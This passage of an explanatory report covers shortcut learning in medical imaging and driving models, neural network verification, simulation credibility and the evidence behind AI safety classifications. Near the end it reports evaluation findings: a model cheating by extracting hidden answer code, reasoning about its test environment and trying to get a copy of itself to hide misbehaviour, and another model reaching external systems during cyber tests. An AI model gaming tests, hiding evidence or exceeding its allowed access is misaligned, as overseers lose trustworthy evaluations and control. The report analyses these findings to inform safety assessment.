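3. Edit or remove the cue and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Test at sites that supplied no training data.
5. Examine which features the model uses.
6. Retrain the model, restrict its use, or accept the shortcut and monitor it.

#### Listing candidates

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, uneven patient populations and hospital routines as common sources of shortcuts in medical images. The staff who took the images are the best people to ask about these. In Zech's study, a network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by department with 100% accuracy, separating those taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The researchers discovered only after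 looking through the images that the departments used different manufacturers' machines and that one set of images was stored with inverted colours.

Software can suggest other possible shortcuts to test. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method that splits an X-ray model's internal signals into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate images showing a collapsed lung from the rest. A language model then rates how likely each of these features is to be spurious.

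A list of shortcuts can still miss cues that people cannot see. In Zech's study, 73% of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital it came from, so covering the metal markers would not have hidden the source.

#### Building conflicting cases

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on drains detects patients who have already been treated and misses those who still need treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

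Newer models that learn from images and written reports together show a similar pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo et al., 2025) tested six such models on one group in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and another in which none did. Five models did better on the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision score.

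For one of the six, MedCLIP, Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But this comparison could not have revealed complete reliance on drains, because every image in the first group had a drain and none in the second did. A classifier that detected only drains would have had an AUC of 0.5 in both groups, with no gap. A more revealing test would check whether the model ranks patients with a collapsed lung and no drain above patients with a drain and no collapsed lung.

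The cue labels also need checking. Software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images labelled "no drain", and three of them had a drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but even modest errors matter. If 20% of the "diseased, no marker" group in the earlier example actually had a marker, the marker reader would score 20% there instead of zero. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reduces such errors by discarding images whose drain label is uncertain, although this may also discard images with the faintest drains.

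Even with perfect labels, conflicting cases may differ from the others in other ways. A lung collapse without a drain may be smaller and harder for anyone to see, so a performance gap between the groups does not prove that the model uses the drain.

#### Editing the cue

Editing an image can test whether a network relies on a shortcut, because the patient stays the same. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied networks trained on images of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and images of patients without it from another. They swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of disease, and one typical of the other collection lowered them. To check whether the networks were simply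 reacting to a damaged image, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect.

Removing a whole input is a cruder version of the same test. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six large models multiple-choice medical questions with images, then changed the questions in several ways. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Change | Correct before | Correct after |
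|---|---|---|
| Images removed, *New England Journal of Medicine* questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Images removed, *JAMA* questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Images removed, 175 questions that clinicians judged to need them | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options also reordered, same 175 questions without images | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Image replaced by one that fits a wrong option, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions. The model scored well above that without the images, possibly because it had seen some of the questions in training or had learned which answers are common. In the last row, the new image made a different option correct, and the model often failed to switch to it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the replacement images may have been harder to read.

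Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without any images, and often described the missing images in detail. They also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. This model beat the leading models on the held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

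These results are strong evidence that the benchmark scores don't prove a model can read X-rays. They are weaker evidence about what a model does when it has the image, since GPT-5 did much better on the 175 questions with images than without them. Both studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for later models.

#### Testing at outside sites

DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers then trained networks on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, which had less obvious differences, but these networks also did poorly elsewhere.

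A good result at an outside site is less conclusive than a bad one, because some shortcuts also work at other sites. Hospitals in many countries treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that only detects drains could pass a test in all of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, part of the external score may also come from a shortcut.

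Geirhos and colleagues recommend test data that clearly differ from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and cause most current models to perform poorly. The third condition is useful for comparing models. A test that supports a safety claim should represent the conditions of use and include the known conflicts, whether or not other models do well on it.

#### Looking inside the model

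Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the maps highlighted side markers and image edges as well as the lungs, and the researchers used them to decide what to edit.

Another method is to train a small classifier on a model's internal features to see what information they contain. Sourget and colleagues recovered patients' sex this way from all six models, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.97, but they point out that this does not show the models use sex to make a diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls containing such information cue encoding and using it cue reliance, and says that stronger evidence of reliance requires changing the cue or its link to the diagnosis. Examining a model's features is therefore a good way to find cues worth editing, but a poor substitute for editing them and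 seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

### Shortcuts in driving

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studies a driving system that takes a list of nearby objects and their positions as input, because camera images are hard to edit realistically. With a list, the researchers could easily move or delete one object at a time in a simulator. When they moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the system still steered as if the roadworks were in its own. When they deleted the traffic cones but left the warning sign and obstacle in place, it did not react. The cones alone seemed to trigger the manoeuvre, probably because the training data contained little variety in roadworks. Errors in detecting objects could not explain the failure, because the system had received every object's true position.

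The system had one of the best published scores on several simulator benchmarks. On one of them, its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the researchers left the test town out of its training data. That town had supplied almost 40% of the data, so some of the fall may have come from less varied training rather than from the system no longer being able to rely on memorised streets.

A planner can also score well on a driving benchmark without observing current traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a camera-based planner's current images with stored information from earlier drives through the same place. The planner also received its own speed, acceleration and route command. It scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information.

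NAVSIM judges a plan over only four seconds, and if the car is already braking for a red light, that strongly suggests what the planner should do next. The planner without cameras also drove more cautiously, which was enough to keep it out of trouble for four seconds. Its scores dropped much further on two other benchmarks, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. The experiment shows that a planner can score high on NAVSIM without reacting to traffic, but not that the camera-based planner fails to react.

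Sometimes the shortcut comes from the test software. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark, can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. Engineers should check which component is steering before they attribute a turn to the model.

#### The Tempe crash

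On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators reported that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

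People mostly cross at crosswalks, so this assumption would hold in most test drives but fail in the cases that matter most. The NTSB described it as a gap in the design, so it may not strictly have been a learned shortcut. The same test would still have exposed it, by separately scoring the system on pedestrians crossing elsewhere, including some pushing bicycles. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

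### Larger models and better data

Geirhos and colleagues warned that larger datasets seldom remove shortcuts, because the same correlations appear in the extra data. Later evidence suggests that scale often helps but is not enough. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an audit of 194 models. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones, even on altered tests.

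Pathology models examine images of tissue. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, so an image can reveal where it came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it tested strongly encoded the centre an image came from. The models tended to confuse different kinds of cancer when the images came from the same centre.

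Researchers measure this reliance with a robustness index, which is higher when a model's internal features group images more by biology and less by the medical centre they came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study in which 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust.

Targeted training can do more. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training against these differences raised the index by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tested, bringing most of them to about 0.9. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) says the benchmark behind these scores covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. But the index measures what a model encodes, so a hospital would still need to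 check the model's diagnoses.

### Retrain, restrict or accept

The simplest way to retrain is to break the correlation in the data. In the marker example, giving each conflicting image nine times the weight of the others would make the marker useless as a clue. Zech and colleagues' balanced training set did something similar, and the gap between hospitals almost disappeared. Rebalancing works only for cues the developer has identified and labelled. It can also remove real information, since a patient's age or sex may be medically relevant.

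*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading correlations. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with correlations they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

After retraining a model on new data, developers need a control to tell whether the data caused any improvement. In *LaWanle* (2026), a study of how driving models handle turns, two retrained models passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns on one benchmark than the models they started from. But a control trained equally long without new data passed 9 points more than one trained half as long, so most of the gain came from longer training. Developers should also test the retrained model on fresh conflicting cases, because it may have switched to another cue.

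If retraining does not work, the developer can restrict the system to cases where the shortcut cannot affect the result. An emergency department could use a collapsed-lung classifier only for patients without a drain, but would then have to judge it by its performance on those patients. For the older network that Pedersen and colleagues cite, the relevant AUC is 0.770, not 0.940.

Accepting a shortcut is reasonable only if the correlation is stable, errors do little harm and someone monitors it. In the marker example, the hospital could check 100 patients with a confirmed diagnosis each month and raise an alarm if 84 or fewer had the marker. If the true rate stayed at 90%, about 4% of months would bring a false alarm. If the rate fell to 80%, the hospital would notice within the first month 87% of the time. The 100 patients must include those the classifier missed, so the hospital has to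 confirm diagnoses by a method that does not depend on the classifier.

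## Judging and relaxing caution in safety claims about learned systems

A system that has learned a shortcut can be less safe than its test scores indicate. Safety claims about learned systems can also be too cautious, or rest on proxy evidence with unmeasured error. For example, analysts calculate loose bounds on a network's output, manufacturers test automated cars in simulators, and AI developers apply strict safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. In each case, someone must choose between reanalysing existing evidence and running a new test. As with aircraft and rockets, reanalysis is more suitable when the inputs are in doubt, and a new test when the doubt is about the model itself.

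### Bounds on a network's output

Many neural networks use relu, an operation that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a tiny network might calculate relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Only one term can be positive at a time, so the sum never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to bound a network's output, treats the two terms separately. Each can reach 1, so the bound is 2. If the acceptance limit is 1.5, the network fails. Splitting the range at 0 gives a better answer:

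- For x from 0 to 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second is 0.
- For x from −1 to 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1.

The bound is now 1, and the network passes. Nobody ran a test or changed the network, because all the excess caution came from the calculation.

The analyst could have worked out how large this hidden conservatism might be before removing it. Setting x to 1 gives an output of 1, so the true maximum lies between 1 and 2, and the first bound was at most 1 too high. For larger networks, analysts use an attack, a program that searches for the worst input. The true maximum lies between the highest output the attack finds and the bound.

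Reanalysis works well here because the analyst has the network's exact equations. Repeating it is also safe, unlike repeating the random sampling of reactor runs. An analyst can try ten valid bounding methods and keep the lowest bound, since the true maximum cannot exceed any of them.

#### How tight the bounds are

Interval arithmetic ignores the relations between values inside the network, so its bounds get looser with each layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and difference, and the next adds these two results. The output is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4.

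They also used interval arithmetic for some of the layers in three image classifiers and compared the resulting bounds with those from a tighter method. The bounds agreed almost exactly for the smallest classifier, differed by up to 5.6 for the next, which had twice as many layers, and differed by up to 792 for the deepest. All the bounds were still valid, but a bound that is hundreds of units too wide can't support a useful claim.

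Tighter methods track the relations between values. Complete methods also split the problem into cases, as in the example, until they prove the property or find an input that violates it. The number of cases can double with each split, so a network with 30 relu operations whose inputs could be positive or negative may need more than a billion cases.

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same image classifier. Each method tried to prove that no change of a given total size to an image could make the classifier mislabel it.

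| Method | Images proved safe | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 3 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8 s |
| BICCOS, which splits into cases | 13.5% | 123 s |
| New method | 39.5% | 25 s |
| New method with splitting | 49% | 49 s |
| Most that any method could prove | 63.5% | – |

The last row comes from an attack, and the classifier mislabelled the other 36.5% of images either before or after the attack changed them. An engineer with only the first method would have concluded that almost nothing could be guaranteed about this classifier, although at least 49% of the images were safe. Nobody knows whether the 14.5% of images between the last two rows are safe. They should count as failures in a safety claim and be reported separately in an estimate of the classifier's real robustness.

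#### How large the networks are

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but a listing does not mean that any tool proved something about the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for a network from a family that the competition lists at 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The ACAS Xu networks, by comparison, have about 13,000.

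Large language models are far beyond this range. One set of problems in the competition used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another set concerned a filter for unsafe sentences. A language model first converted each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covered only the small network that classified those numbers. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method for exact proofs when an attacker may change a few inputs by any amount. It evaluates the method on networks of up to thousands of neurons and leaves language models to future work.

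The verification software needs checking too. In the competition's regular track, three of the seven tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling and is not claimed to give proofs. The organisers also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. Engineers should therefore leave a small margin between the bound and the limit, and confirm important proofs with a second tool.

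A correct proof covers only the stated property. An engineer could prove that small changes to an X-ray never alter a classifier's diagnosis, even if the classifier diagnoses pneumonia from a metal marker in the image. If the engineer doubts that the stated inputs and property match real use, a tighter bound won't help and a test is needed.

### Simulation for automated driving

No current verifier can bound the behaviour of a whole automated car in traffic, so manufacturers combine road and track tests with simulation. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools used as evidence. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) report that the regulation's rules cover the team's experience, the supporting proofs and the traceability of the documentation. They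 consider the rules a useful baseline, but general and qualitative.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted similar rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, and UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The text appears to be UN Regulation No. 185, judging by the amendments that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation.

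Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. The 1958 agreement behind UN vehicle regulations normally gives governments six months to object, so manufacturers should confirm the date before relying on it.

The regulation requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft parallel text, explains that the draft relies on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. Manufacturers will therefore have to propose and defend much of the detail, including how large a simulator's error may be. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the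 technology.

#### Why credible parts are not enough

A driving simulator is a chain of models, often from different suppliers, each representing a component such as the camera, the driving software or the brakes. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that credible models do not guarantee a credible chain, because errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable total.

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 2 m short of it. In the simulation, the car detects the obstacle at 70 m, reacts after 0.6 seconds and brakes at 6.5 m/s². It covers 15 m while reacting and 48.1 m while braking, so it stops 6.9 m short. Each model's supplier has shown that the model's error is at most 5%. The table gives the distance left if the real car is 5% worse than the simulation (illustrative figures).

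| Error | Distance left |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 m |
| Detects the obstacle at 66.5 m | 3.4 m |
| Reacts 5% more slowly | 6.2 m |
| Brakes 5% less strongly | 4.4 m |
| All three | 0.1 m |

The car meets the 2 m requirement with any one of these errors but fails with all three. If the errors were independent, combining them by the square root of the sum of squares would reduce the distance by 4.4 m and leave 2.5 m, which passes. But rain can shorten the detection distance and weaken the braking at the same time, so using this method requires evidence that the errors are independent.

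Both calculations also assume that the models don't affect one another. Hard braking tips a car's nose down, which could point the camera at the road just when it needs to see the obstacle. Separate tests of the camera and the brakes would not show this.

Barbedienne and colleagues review several ways to find out which model in a chain matters most, and find none that is adequate. Sensitivity analysis can take many runs. For a chain with 50 parameters, checking small changes around one scenario takes 51 runs, but a method that covers the whole range, with 1,000 samples, takes about 52,000. Sensitivity analysis also measures the influence of single parameters, not of a whole component model. Engineers can't remove a component to measure its influence, because the next one would have no input. The researchers suggest replacing the component with a deliberately degraded version, though they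 have not tested this experimentally.

In the braking example, the degraded versions would show that detection matters most, so the manufacturer should start by validating the detection model more closely. Engineers can use this kind of reanalysis to decide where to spend test money, but only tests of the complete car can reveal an interaction that the chain leaves out. Those tests should include conditions likely to cause several errors at once, such as a wet road at dusk. Engineers can then compare the measured stopping distances with simulations of the same runs to estimate the bias and scatter of the whole chain.

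### Precautionary classification of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models sometimes classify a model as dangerous without having shown that it is. OpenAI sorts models by whether they reach a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as biology and cyber security, and applies stricter safeguards at each level. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but could not rule it out. In February 2026, it took the same approach to the risk of cyber attacks using GPT-5.3-Codex. In *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, Coulton (2025) reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk.

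Classifying a model as High because tests were inconclusive is like assuming that undocumented waste drums contain plutonium. Both respond to real uncertainty, so only data can justify dropping them. An analyst can see how cautious a dose estimate is by comparing it with a best estimate, but a later reader can't tell from a High classification whether the model was close to the threshold or far below it. To avoid creating hidden conservatism, the developer should record which tests were inconclusive and what result would have been low enough for a lower classification.

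#### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let one group use AI models from mid-2025. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

This result is too imprecise to show that AI gives novices no help, though a developer might read it that way. The percentages correspond to about four successes among 77 people in the AI group and five among 76 in the other group, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.2 to 2.8, which is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

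Suppose the developer had decided in advance to relax the safeguards if AI did not double a novice's chance of finishing the whole series. Too few people succeeded in this trial to rule out a doubling, and reanalysing the data would not change that. If AI made no difference, a new trial would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured a more common outcome, such as the number of steps completed, but they would then have to show that completing more steps predicts finishing the series.

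The trial also covered only novices, particular tasks and models that are now more than a year old. Newer models are generally more capable, so applying the trial's result to them would probably underestimate the risk.

#### One model, three time horizons

In the next case, the result depends on how the evaluators score the test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

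| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and which rule is cautious depends on the claim. Counting cheating as failure is cautious for a claim that the model can do useful work unaided, but it may be optimistic for a claim that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill.

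If a developer required stricter safeguards above, say, 50 hours, reanalysis could show either that they were required or that they weren't. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It would be better to repair the tasks, set the scoring rule in advance and run the test again. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the new test should vary the wording too.

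METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable as a judgement, but it replaces one piece of proxy evidence with two others. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. It says the agreement did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

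#### What would justify relaxing a precaution

A developer would first have to state the concern as a numerical claim, such as "access to this model does not double a novice's chance of success". The upper end of the uncertainty interval, not just the best estimate, would then have to fall below that number. The evidence should come from the current model with the tools that users will have, and from people with no stake in the result. Better safeguards may make a model acceptable to release, but they do not show that it lacks the ability.

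Collecting such evidence may take longer than the model stays in use. In that case, the developer can keep the classification and reduce the burden it creates, for example by giving vetted laboratories fuller access. The precaution would still apply to everyone else, and the developer would learn from monitoring how the laboratories use the model.

Evidence can also lead to more caution. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. The company also paused its largest planned training run of that kind. A developer that had relaxed its cyber precautions because earlier tests were inconclusive would have had less protection against such an incident.

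### Does the engineering procedure carry over?

Engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the procedure for reactors and aircraft applies to general-purpose models. The dispute is mostly about safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* (2024) that AI developers should make them, and suggested four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy despite being capable, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

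In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI. They work on safety assurance and law at the University of York.

The procedure arguably carries over to learned systems because its basic logic does not depend on physics. Any measurement has an error, any test covers a limited range, and two people can use up the same margin without noticing. The 5% errors in the driving simulator add up, as did the three problems that used up the margin in the worker's dose, and the biology trial's small numbers would be a problem in any field.

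Some critics doubt that safety cases work well even in engineering. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Her objection applies more strongly to an AI developer that wants to release a product, and it is a reason to have a separate team argue that the system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrives soon. His prediction does not address whether such safety cases would work if companies made them.

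#### No governing equations

A more basic objection is that nobody has equations for the properties that matter. Engineers know a network's exact weights, but they have no formula for calculating from them the chance that a novice completes a dangerous experiment with the network's help. They also have no counterpart to the fire Froude number for judging whether two models, or a benchmark and a real task, are similar enough for a result from one to apply to the other.

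This is the strongest reason to extrapolate less confidently from AI tests than engineers do from theirs, but the range check is still needed. If it is hard to establish that two cases are similar, the developer should rely more on tests of the actual system and claim less about conditions those tests didn't cover.

#### Unknown failure modes

Engineering has unknown failure modes too, such as the cracking of Orion's heat shield. The shield's material, however, behaved the same way in a test as it would have in flight under the same conditions. A general-purpose model may behave differently when tested, because its input can include signs of the test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

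A model that can recognise tests undermines the formula for tests without failures, which holds only for cases like those tested. Its clean record may show only how it behaves in tests. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says traditional testing before release cannot settle whether they have, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

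#### Updates

Developers change their models often, and an update can invalidate earlier tests. Nuclear operators face a milder version of this problem when they revise a computer code. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR carried over its earlier finding that small developments of GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. It did so because it found no changes critical to those risks in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and because the model's time horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, was on trend.

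That is a sound range check for a single update, but small changes accumulate. Even by METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about four times as long. An evaluator who compared each release only with the one before could have approved the whole increase without noticing it. An AI developer could track the accumulated change, as the US rule for reactor codes requires, for example by running a full set of new tests whenever the time horizon has doubled since the last full set.

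OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the company's released models and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The condition on integrations matters more, because connecting a model to a new tool can immediately give it a dangerous ability.
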